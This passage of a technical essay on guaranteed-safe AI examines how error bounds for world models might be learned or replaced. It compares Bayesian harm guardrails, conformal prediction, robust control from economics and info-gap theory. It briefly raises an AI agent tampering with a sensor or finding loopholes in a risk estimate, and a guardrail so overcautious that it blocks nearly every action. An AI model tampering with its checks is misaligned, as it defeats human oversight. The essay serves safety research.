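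Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for judging harm. If an AI system runs a ventilator and "nothing" means that the machine stops, the patient would have been harmed anyway, so even careless treatment satisfies the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this by defining harm relative to a default that depends on the context, which for a ventilator could be ordinary competent care. Somebody then has to choose that default and model its outcome.

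The baseline is most useful where the AI system has little influence on what people do. In the same comment on paralysis, Dalrymple suggests robots that install solar panels without injuring animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that speak to people only through a highly structured script. Developers could test how thousands of people respond to each line of a 20-line script, but they couldn't test everything a robot might say in open conversation. They would still need to decide what to assume about someone who deliberately climbs onto the roof while the robot is working.

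## Whether the error bound can be learned from data

Control engineers get their error bounds from physics and long experience, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a world that includes people, markets and other AI systems. A developer could instead try to estimate from data how often or how badly the world model is wrong.

### How much testing a small error rate takes

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability of staying safe over n steps, where ε is the model's chance of error per step. The bound stays high over many steps only if ε is very small. If ε is one in 10,000, the bound falls to 37% over 10,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about one in a million.

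Suppose a tester checks the model on N independent steps and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3/N, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with this confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million steps with no errors, or about 4.7 million with one error.

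The rule also weakens the conclusion that Dalrymple and colleagues draw from a self-driving car's million miles without intervention. At 95% confidence, that record supports only an upper limit of three failures per million miles, not one. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without any.

Three million steps is 300 times the length of the 10,000-step task, and the ratio is the same for longer tasks. A 99% guarantee for a year of operation would take 300 years of failure-free testing, or one year on 300 independent copies. But 300 failure-free runs of the policy itself would support the same 99% guarantee without a world model or a proof. Testing the model is more useful than testing the policy if the tester can do it without risking harm, or can reuse the result for many policies. Reuse requires an error rate that holds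 for every policy, including those a planner finds by searching.

The tester must also be able to recognise an error. This is easy if the model gives a range for the next state and the state falls outside it. If the model gives only probabilities, a single observation can rarely show that they were wrong.

Finally, the tested steps have to resemble the later ones. In the worked example, even three million steps with the controller switched off would provide no information about delay in the actuator.

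### Bounding harm with a list of theories

A developer can use a Bayesian learner instead of testing a single model. The learner starts with a prior weight on each of several theories and updates the weights as evidence arrives. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to put an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm. A guardrail would use this bound to block any action whose estimated risk is too high.

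One of the theories is assumed to be right, but it is not known which one. A majority of the theories could be wrong. The highest risk estimate from any theory can never be below the true risk, but relying on it would let a single far-fetched theory block everything. The guardrail therefore ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible enough.

For their main result, rank the theories by current weight. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so for every action and at every time

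P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm) among the kept theories

The data don't have to be independent, because a theory can describe a whole sequence of changing conditions. The proof uses the fact that, if the true theory generates the data, one divided by its weight does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight.

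Suppose a learner in the worked example gives 90% of the weight to a theory in which the actuator acts immediately and 10% to one in which it acts one step late. Data recorded with the controller off fit both theories equally well, so the weights stay the same however long the recording lasts. With δ = 5%, the result requires α below 0.005, which keeps the late theory in the set. The guardrail then rejects u = −1.1x because the deviation would grow without limit under the late theory. A tester who only counted errors in the same data would have approved that controller.

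This is an advantage over testing a single model, but it depends on someone having included a late actuator in the list of theories, because the theorem requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weights tend to concentrate on the theories that best predict the observations. Those theories can still be badly wrong about harm, as the prompt theory is here.

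*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a guardrail of this kind called Scientist AI, describes a related gap. If a scenario has a probability of zero, the probability of harm given that scenario is undefined. A learner with no theory of delays, for example, could not answer "How risky is this if the actuator is late?" The paper proposes rejecting questions whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, but this helps only if someone thinks to ask about the scenario.

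### Tiny priors and posteriors nobody can compute

A general world model would need an enormous list of theories, so the true one would start with very little weight. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, and the true theory takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text. Its prior weight is then about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 95% confidence requires α below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would have to include almost every theory that the data had not ruled out, and some of those would predict harm from nearly any action.

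Bengio and colleagues found this kind of overcaution even in a small test. An agent chose repeatedly among ten slot-machine arms, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The true rule was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

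Some theories are hard to tell apart with any amount of data. For example, under one theory an observation indicates harm when harm occurs, and under another it indicates harm when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, the two theories make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change. If the sensor fails, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues point out that a guardrail that has kept both theories could still block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

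The guardrail also needs the weights, which are infeasible to compute exactly for any large list. Dalrymple and colleagues expect larger neural networks, trained for longer, to approximate these weights better. But an approximation has its own error, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for it and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

Later work from Bengio's group takes up part of this problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a network trained to approximate the Bayesian answer, with no reward for what its predictions bring about. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, one whose errors combine to let a serious harm past the guardrail. They group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors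 in any group before training, and training raises that share by a factor of at most C, then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because a serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both arguments are about how networks learn, and the paper acknowledges that the requirement meant to keep C small is difficult to certify by observing the network's behaviour.

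Even if both arguments succeed, they bound only the network's distance from the Bayesian answer, which may itself be wrong about the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, meaning the beliefs that follow from the prior and the data. Their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which are a large part of what a control engineer needs an error bound to cover.

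### Learning while the system runs

A learner can also use its list of candidate models to choose actions before it knows which model is right. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), the system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. It can also favour actions that will rule models out.

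For example, suppose the machine is at x = 1 with no earlier correction pending, and the list contains two versions with a = 1.2, one with a prompt actuator and one with a late actuator. The fast controller u = −1.1x is unsafe under the late version, so the system uses u = −0.5x, which is stable under both. One step with this controller is safe and identifies the delay. If the next state is 0.7, the actuator is prompt and the system can switch to the fast controller. If it is 1.2, the actuator is late and the system keeps using u = −0.5x.

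The method needs an action that is safe under every remaining model, and the list must still contain an accurate model. Fulton and Platzer show how to generate new models together with updated safety proofs, but their techniques apply when designers can describe how reality is likely to differ from their current model. That description is the same kind of prior knowledge an engineer uses to choose an uncertainty set.

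A more recent method learns the set of models itself. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent takes its own action only if a pessimistic estimate over the learned set stays within a safety budget. Otherwise it follows a policy already known to be safe until the episode ends. In place of an error bound, the safety lemma assumes that the learned set is well calibrated in every episode, so that it contains the true dynamics with high probability.

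In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) rely on trusted mentors for safety. Their agent normally receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a loss as bad as −L is possible, so it avoids novel situations once it has learned to expect high rewards. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will not trigger an event with a simple enough description unless a mentor has triggered it first.

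The true environment still needs positive prior weight, but a small weight weakens the performance bound much less here because the bound depends only on the weight's logarithm. A weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, contributes a factor of about 69. The developer has to trust that the mentors are safe, but it may be easier to judge mentors by their record than to judge a model of everything they might encounter. However, an agent confined to what its mentors have already done may be of little use for work that no person knows how to do safely. The underlying ideal agent also cannot be computed exactly.

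Some learning controllers have become unstable despite proofs of stability. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues found this in simulations of adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the plant as they run. Small, fast dynamics left out of the model could make the control loops unstable when combined with certain inputs or persistent disturbances.

### Measuring the size of past errors

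Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to build a region meant to contain the next answer. It doesn't require a list of theories or any particular probability distribution. In *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2026) use it to produce the uncertainty set for a robust controller. They object that designers usually specify these sets by hand from domain knowledge.

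Suppose a factory makes many versions of the machine in the worked example, and a program predicts a from each version's design. The engineer sets aside 99 machines that were not used to train the program and measures how far each prediction is from the true a. To cover 95% of new machines, the engineer takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 0.28 and the program predicts 1.2 for a new machine, the uncertainty set runs from 0.92 to 1.48.

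The method works because the new machine's error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. This requires the machines to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new one with any of the others would not change the probabilities.

Patel and colleagues apply the method to linear systems with many variables, where matrices replace a. They prove that if the set covers the true matrices with probability 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate, then with at least that probability the performance gap between the robust controller and the best possible controller is at most a stated limit. The limit is zero when the set contains only the true system, and it never falls as the set grows. Across several engineering systems, they report a smaller average gap than with alternatives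 such as H∞ control, a standard robust design method.

The controller has to stabilise every system in a ball around the predicted matrices. The ball allows errors in every direction, including coupling between channels that the real system may not have. If the ball is too large, no controller can stabilise every system in it, so the method produces none. Nobody observes the true matrices directly, so the calibration data consist of estimates from recorded motion, and the paper extends the method to allow for the noise in those estimates.

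The 95% is an average across machines. If 10% of the machines go to hot climates, the set could cover only half of those and all the others, and overall coverage would still be 95%. The 95% is also an average over the different selections of calibration machines the engineer might make. With 99 calibration machines, about one selection in 40 gives a set that covers fewer than 90% of new machines.

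Guarding against rare failures again requires a lot of data. A finite region that misses at most one case in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. In the setting Patel and colleagues study, each case is a separate design with its own recorded motion.

Coverage also applies only to the quantity the engineer measured. A set that contains the true value of a for 95% of new machines gives no protection if their actuators all respond late.

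Exchangeability fails if conditions change after calibration, including when the AI system itself changes them. Adaptive versions of the method widen the region after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. With a target miss rate of 10% and a typical step size of 0.01, one miss lowers the rate used to set the region from 10% to 9.1%, and each success raises it by 0.1 percentage points. This can keep the long-run miss rate near the target even as conditions drift, but because the region widens only after a miss, the adjustment comes too late if the miss itself is catastrophic.

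### A learned model that vouches for itself

Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) present a traffic-control system that combines adaptive conformal forecasts with a learned world model and a safety theorem in their preprint, *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*. They criticise earlier methods because their guarantees depend on assumptions that researchers rarely check, such as a limit on model error, and they try to check those assumptions.

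The system learns a score for how far traffic is from an uncongested state, and it chooses actions that should bring the score down when queues or waiting times are too long. If the world model's error is below a threshold, the theorem limits how badly the system violates its traffic limits in the long run. The threshold is

(c + κ·d) / (L·(1 + J))

Here c is a small allowance, κ is how fast the score must fall for a given violation, and d is the average violation. L limits how steeply the score can change, and J limits how strongly the next state responds to the current one. With L = 2.41 and J = 1.23, Chandra and colleagues compute a threshold of 0.089. They measure a model error of 0.074 and conclude that the theorem applies.

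The proof requires J to describe real traffic. The appendix says that the true dynamics are unavailable and uses the learned model's derivative "as a proxy". So the check on whether the model is close enough to reality assumes that the model responds to changes as real traffic does. If the J of real traffic were above about 1.68, roughly 37% higher than the model's, the threshold would fall below 0.074 and the check would fail.

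The designers also set J partly by constraining the network's weights during training. A tighter constraint would lower J and raise the threshold without changing the traffic. It might also raise the measured error, but the calculation would still contain no evidence of how strongly real traffic responds.

The worked example shows that this substitution can hide the size of an effect the model leaves out. To find how strongly the previous correction affects the next state, an engineer could differentiate the model's equation, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t). The result is zero because the equation has no delay, but the true value on the late machine is 1.

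The error of 0.074 is an average over held-out data, so it puts no useful limit on the error in any particular transition. The threshold derived in the appendix also divides by the typical size of the state, a factor the stated theorem omits. With that factor included, the check passes only if the typical size is below about 1.2.

In simulations of a grid of 16 intersections, the system had no violations in 95.2% of episodes, compared with 69% for a standard learning method. These results are evidence about the simulator under the tested conditions, and the theorem does not strengthen that evidence.

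### Which assumptions are easier to check

Each method replaces the engineer's bound with a different assumption.

| Method | Assumption in place of the engineer's bound | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | Later steps resemble the tested ones | Errors during use |
| Bayesian guardrail | The true theory is on the list, and the computed weights are close enough | Every listed theory predicts badly |
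| Trusted mentors | The mentors avoid harm | A mentor causes harm |
| Conformal set | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Too many misses |
| Traffic theorem | Real traffic responds as the learned model does | Experiments on real traffic |

The conformal assumption is easiest to check when cases repeat and misses are harmless. A factory can measure another hundred machines and count how many fall outside their sets. It then has a tested figure of 0.28, where an engineer might have guessed 0.3, and a warning if production changes. This improves on a hand-picked bound, although engineers' own bounds were already most credible for motors and machines.

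The Bayesian assumption is weaker about the future, since a theory on the list can describe changing conditions. But it is harder to check than a typical engineering bound. An engineer can bench-test a machine to see whether a is within 0.3 of 1.2, but no such test can show that a list of theories about the world is complete. In worst-case identification, data likewise only narrow a set that the engineer chose beforehand. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope that bounds based on partial explanations could remove the need for a single theory right about everything, but leave this as an open problem.

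A developer using conformal prediction for an economy or a population of AI systems would have to argue that the next decade is interchangeable with the last, while one using the Bayesian method would have to argue that somebody has already written down a correct theory of that economy or population. Both claims are much harder to defend than the claim that a motor tested on Monday will behave the same way on Friday.

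## What can be claimed when no error bound is trusted

Central banks must set interest rates without knowing how far their models are from the real economy. Economists have used robust control for such decisions since the 1990s. Info-gap decision theory, which comes from mechanical engineering, takes a different approach to similar problems. Neither method requires a trusted error bound, so neither can guarantee as much as a robust-control proof that relies on one.

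### Robust control in economics

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control for a decision-maker who has one model of the economy and doesn't fully trust it. They call it the approximating model, and it does the job of the engineer's nominal model. The uncertainty set consists of all models within a certain relative entropy of it. If the approximating model gives an outcome x the probability density φ(x) and an alternative gives it ψ(x), the relative entropy is

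D(ψ, φ) = ∫ ψ(x) · ln[ψ(x) / φ(x)] dx

This is zero when the two models agree, and large when the alternative assigns substantial probability to an event that is nearly impossible under the approximating model.

The decision-maker looks for the policy that does best against an imaginary opponent who picks the most damaging alternative to the approximating model. In one common version, the opponent may pick any alternative but incurs a penalty of θ·D. The larger θ is, the closer the opponent stays to the approximating model. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robustness* lists what the alternatives can represent, including parameters that change over time and variables missing from the model. A late actuator would be one such alternative. *Robust Permanent Income* (Hansen et al.) points out that the decision-maker doesn't believe the worst-case model, which is only a by-product of the planning.

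An engineer would take the size of the uncertainty set from an error bound, but economists choose it by asking how wrong the model could be without the data showing it.

### Detection error probability

The detection error probability is the chance of mistaking one model for another in a given amount of data. To estimate it, Hansen et al. simulate many samples from the approximating model and count how often the worst-case model fits them better. They then do the reverse with samples from the worst-case model, and average the two error rates:

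p = ½ (p_A + p_B)

If the data can't distinguish the models at all, p is 50%, the same as guessing. The economist picks a value of p that seems reasonable and calculates θ from it. Hansen and Sargent (2010) write in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* that this can "discipline empirically plausible amounts of robustness".

Suppose the approximating model says that consumption grows by 0.5% a quarter on average, with normally distributed variation around that mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A rival model has the same variation, but its mean is lower by d points. The model whose mean is closer to the sample average fits better, so with n quarters of data

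p = Φ(−d·√n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Mean growth in the rival model | p with 100 quarters of data | p with 400 quarters of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.40% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 0.37% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.30% | 2.3% | 0.003% |

If the economist settles on p = 10% and has 100 quarters of data, d is 0.128 and the set reaches down to mean growth of about 0.37%. To find θ, suppose each point of growth is worth one unit to the decision-maker. The opponent then chooses d to minimise

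(0.5 − d) + θ · d² / (2 · 0.5²)

where the fraction is the relative entropy between the two normal distributions. The minimum is at d = 0.25/θ, so a d of 0.128 requires a θ of about 1.95. A policy designed this way prepares for growth of 0.37% a quarter, which after 50 years would leave consumption more than a fifth below the approximating model's forecast. For several widely used consumption models, Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, shows how to compute p exactly, without simulation.

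Economists have had some success using this method to explain share prices. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes the puzzle of why investors demand such high returns for holding shares. In 2000, Thomas Tallarini could reproduce those returns only by assuming a risk-aversion coefficient of around 50 or 75, depending on the model of consumption. Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found such values in people's portfolios or insurance choices. Barillas and coauthors showed in 2009 that modest doubts about the model could have the same effect on prices as extreme risk aversion. For this purpose, though, the set of models only has to describe what investors worry about and doesn't have to include the true one.

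### What the data could not rule out

A robust-control engineer claims that the real system is in a specified set of models around the approximating one. Choosing the set by detection error probability supports a weaker claim, that a sample of the given length would fairly often fail to distinguish the worst-case model from the approximating one. At a fixed detection error probability, going from 100 quarters of data to 400 halves the error in mean growth that the set allows, whether or not the next fifty years resemble the past.

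The set can also exclude models that the data could not rule out. Suppose a rival model matches the approximating model, except that one quarter in a thousand brings an extra fall of 10 points. A record of 100 quarters has a 90% chance of containing no such quarter, so p is about 45%. But the rival's relative entropy is about 0.19, almost six times that of the model with d = 0.128, because such a fall is virtually impossible under the approximating model. A set sized to p = 10% for shifts in the mean therefore excludes the rival.

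The detection error probability also depends on which data the economist imagines. Hansen et al. compare the two models under the new decision rule. For the machine in the worked example, that would mean simulating it with u = −1.1x switched on. Unless the noise is large, a delay would then become obvious within a few steps and the detection error probability would be close to zero, so a set sized this way would leave out the delay. Yet if the engineer's real records all came from tests with the controller off, those records could not have ruled out the delay.

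Balter and Pelsser (2017) relate the radius of the set to the error rates of a hypothetical future test of whether the model is still appropriate. This makes the radius easier to interpret, but it still describes what a test could detect, which may differ from how wrong the model is.

### When people respond to policy

In 1976 Lucas argued that estimates made under one policy are an unreliable guide to the effects of another, an argument economists call the Lucas critique. The blog post *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* explains that the estimated coefficients of an economic model depend on people's expectations, which are formed under the policy then in force. Sargent joined Lucas in pressing the critique at a 1978 conference, well before Sargent's work with Hansen on robust control.

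For example, suppose a central bank has 100 quarters of data in which an extra point of inflation typically came with half a point less unemployment, because the extra inflation took people by surprise. If inflation varied by about one point and other influences moved unemployment by about half a point, a model in which inflation has no effect would have a detection error probability below one in a million, so any reasonable choice of p would exclude it. The bank then raises inflation by two points and keeps it there. Once workers expect the higher inflation and build it into their wage demands, the effect on unemployment disappears, and the excluded model is the right one for the new policy.

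A large enough set could have included the change in behaviour, since its members can have parameters that change over time. But the bank chose the size of the set using data from the old policy, which contained no information about how people would respond to the new one. Hendry and Mizon (2014) make a related criticism, though of the equilibrium models that many macroeconomists use rather than of the use of robust control. They consider these models bound to "break down" when the distributions of economic variables shift.

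### Keeping the doubt from fading

More data can make a robust policy less robust. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) studies this in finance, where developers train trading policies in simulators. To make a policy cautious, they often draw an unknown parameter at random at the start of each simulated run and hide it from the policy. But the policy can gradually infer the parameter from what it observes, and it becomes less cautious as it does. In the growth example, suppose the uncertainty about the mean has an initial standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the mean never changes, 100 quarters of data reduce this to about 0.05.

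Their remedy is a simulator in which the hidden parameter keeps changing, so that on average the changes offset what the policy learns from new observations. They call this stationary ambiguity. In one simulated test, the average return on an asset switched from high to low partway through. A policy trained with a fixed parameter did better before the switch but adjusted slowly afterwards, and a policy trained with a changing parameter did substantially better over the whole period. In a large study of hedging (offsetting the risk of a financial contract), policies trained under stationary ambiguity also did better on real market data.

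This helps when conditions shift by themselves. The designer still has to choose how fast and how far the parameter can move in the simulator, and needs some basis for that choice. Mueller and colleagues also limit the method to processes that the controller cannot affect, so it doesn't answer the Lucas critique and would not cover an AI system that changes its surroundings.

### Info-gap theory and how wrong a model can be

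Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people who have a best guess but don't know how wrong it might be. Ben-Haim and Cogan, in *Paradox of Optimal Learning*, define it with a family of nested sets U(h). The set U(0) contains only the best guess, and the sets grow, usually without limit, as h increases. Nobody has to say how large h really is. The decision-maker instead states a requirement, such as the highest acceptable loss L, and calculates how far the sets can grow before an option could break it:

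robustness = the largest h for which the loss is at most L for every case in U(h)

In the terms used for the worked example, this is a margin. Info-gap theory ranks options by it.

In the power grid example, demand surges with probability q. The risk of a blackout is 0.02 + 0.10q if the AI system reroutes power and 0.05 + 0.01q if it starts the reserve generator. Earlier, the modeller trusted that q was between 0.1 and 0.4. Here, the modeller has only a best guess of 0.25.

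| Highest acceptable risk | Error in q that rerouting tolerates | Error in q that the generator tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0 | Fails at the best guess |
| 5.0% | 0.05 | Fails at the best guess |
| 5.3% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The ranking reverses at a requirement of about 5.33%. At the best guess, rerouting has a risk of 4.5% and looks better than the generator. But if the operator requires a risk of no more than 4.5%, any rise in q violates the requirement. Ben-Haim and Cogan argue more generally that a predicted result has no robustness to errors in the prediction and so is a poor basis for choosing.

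Ben-Haim (2010) argues that the method differs from planning for the worst case. Suppose the operator thinks q could be as high as 0.4, and the law caps the risk at 5%. The generator has the better worst case, 5.4% compared with 6%. But it exceeds the cap for every q above zero, while rerouting meets it up to q = 0.3. Neither option guarantees meeting the cap, so by Ben-Haim's reasoning the operator should reroute, because that meets the cap over a wider range of q. This seems sensible if exceeding the cap slightly is as bad as exceeding it by a lot. If a larger excess is worse, the operator has a reason to prefer the generator.

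### Whether the analysis is only local

Moshe Sniedovich accepts info-gap theory's arithmetic but denies that the theory suits severe uncertainty. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) argues that info-gap robustness is a simple case of worst-case planning, is equivalent to an established measure called the radius of stability, and is inherently local. *Guided tour*, on his website, objects more sharply that the theory claims to provide global robustness but provides robustness only "in the neighborhood of a poor estimate".

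Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets keep expanding. He also says it doesn't assume the best guess is correct, since the question is how wrong the guess can be. He grants that a different guess usually leads to a different decision.

This reply only partly succeeds. The sets can grow without limit, but the calculation stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the ranking. Suppose the grid operator could also import power, and that this would meet the 5.5% cap for every q except those between 0.36 and 0.38. With a best guess of 0.25, importing tolerates an error of only 0.11, so it ranks below the generator, which tolerates 0.25. Yet importing meets the cap for 98% of the possible values of q, and the generator for only half. If the best guess had been 0.6, the generator would have failed even with no error, and importing would have ranked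 higher.

Sniedovich's objection is much weaker against the comparison between the generator and rerouting. The generator meets the 5.5% cap up to q = 0.5 and rerouting only up to 0.35, so the generator meets it wherever rerouting does, regardless of the best guess. The generator is therefore at least as likely as rerouting to meet the cap, whatever the probabilities of different values of q.

Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems" that extend this link to other cases. Under certain conditions, any change that increases robustness also increases the probability of success, or at least doesn't reduce it. He adds that this probability remains unknown and might be very small. Ben-Haim and Cogan also argue that the choice depends less on the initial guess when robustness is large. But the robustness has to be large compared with the real error, whose size the decision-maker doesn't know.

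### Reporting margins for world models

When nobody trusts an error bound for its world model, a GS AI verifier could report a margin, which is the smallest error in the model that would make a plan break its specification. It would also give an example of such an error. This proposal is an inference from the two methods, not an established part of GS AI.

The made-up grid that passed its single-failure check shows how this might help. Losing one generator raised the voltage to 434 kV, and every generator was supposed to stay connected up to 435 kV. An inspector told only that the grid passed would not know where to look for trouble. With a margin report, the inspector would learn that the grid fails if any one of the remaining generators disconnects 1 kV too early, and could then check the settings and find the generator set to 433 kV. Outside experts could also debate whether a 1 kV error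 was plausible without first agreeing on how wrong the whole model might be.

The report would need a separate margin for each kind of error, because a controller such as u = −1.1x can tolerate large errors in a but not a one-step delay. Nobody can report a margin for a kind of error they haven't thought of, and an AI system that searches for the plan with the largest reported margin may choose one that fails under such an error. For example, among controllers of the form u = −k·x, the one with k = 1.2 has the largest margin against errors in a, 1.0, but it is the same controller that failed on the late machine when a planner chose it for speed.

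A single margin also doesn't show how performance changes before the plan fails. QuantEcon compares two decision rules by plotting each rule's range of results against the size of the model error. The more fragile rule does better when the model is nearly right, but its results vary more as the error grows. A verifier could report similar curves to show people what performance they would give up for a larger margin.

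Calculating a margin for a large world model could be as hard as any other verification problem. If a search finds a failure at an error of 0.9, the margin is at most 0.9, but the search may have missed a failure at a smaller error. Only a proof covering every error up to some size can show that the margin is at least that large. Researchers might therefore report that the margin is between 0.4, the lower bound they have proved, and 0.9, where the search found a failure.

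Even an exact margin would not be a probability of safety, because it does not depend on how wrong the model is. Ben-Haim treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgement. For a motor, engineers can base that judgement on tests of similar motors. For a world model that includes people and other AI systems, a regulator could use margins to reject the more fragile of two plans, but would still need other evidence to decide whether the remaining plan was safe enough.
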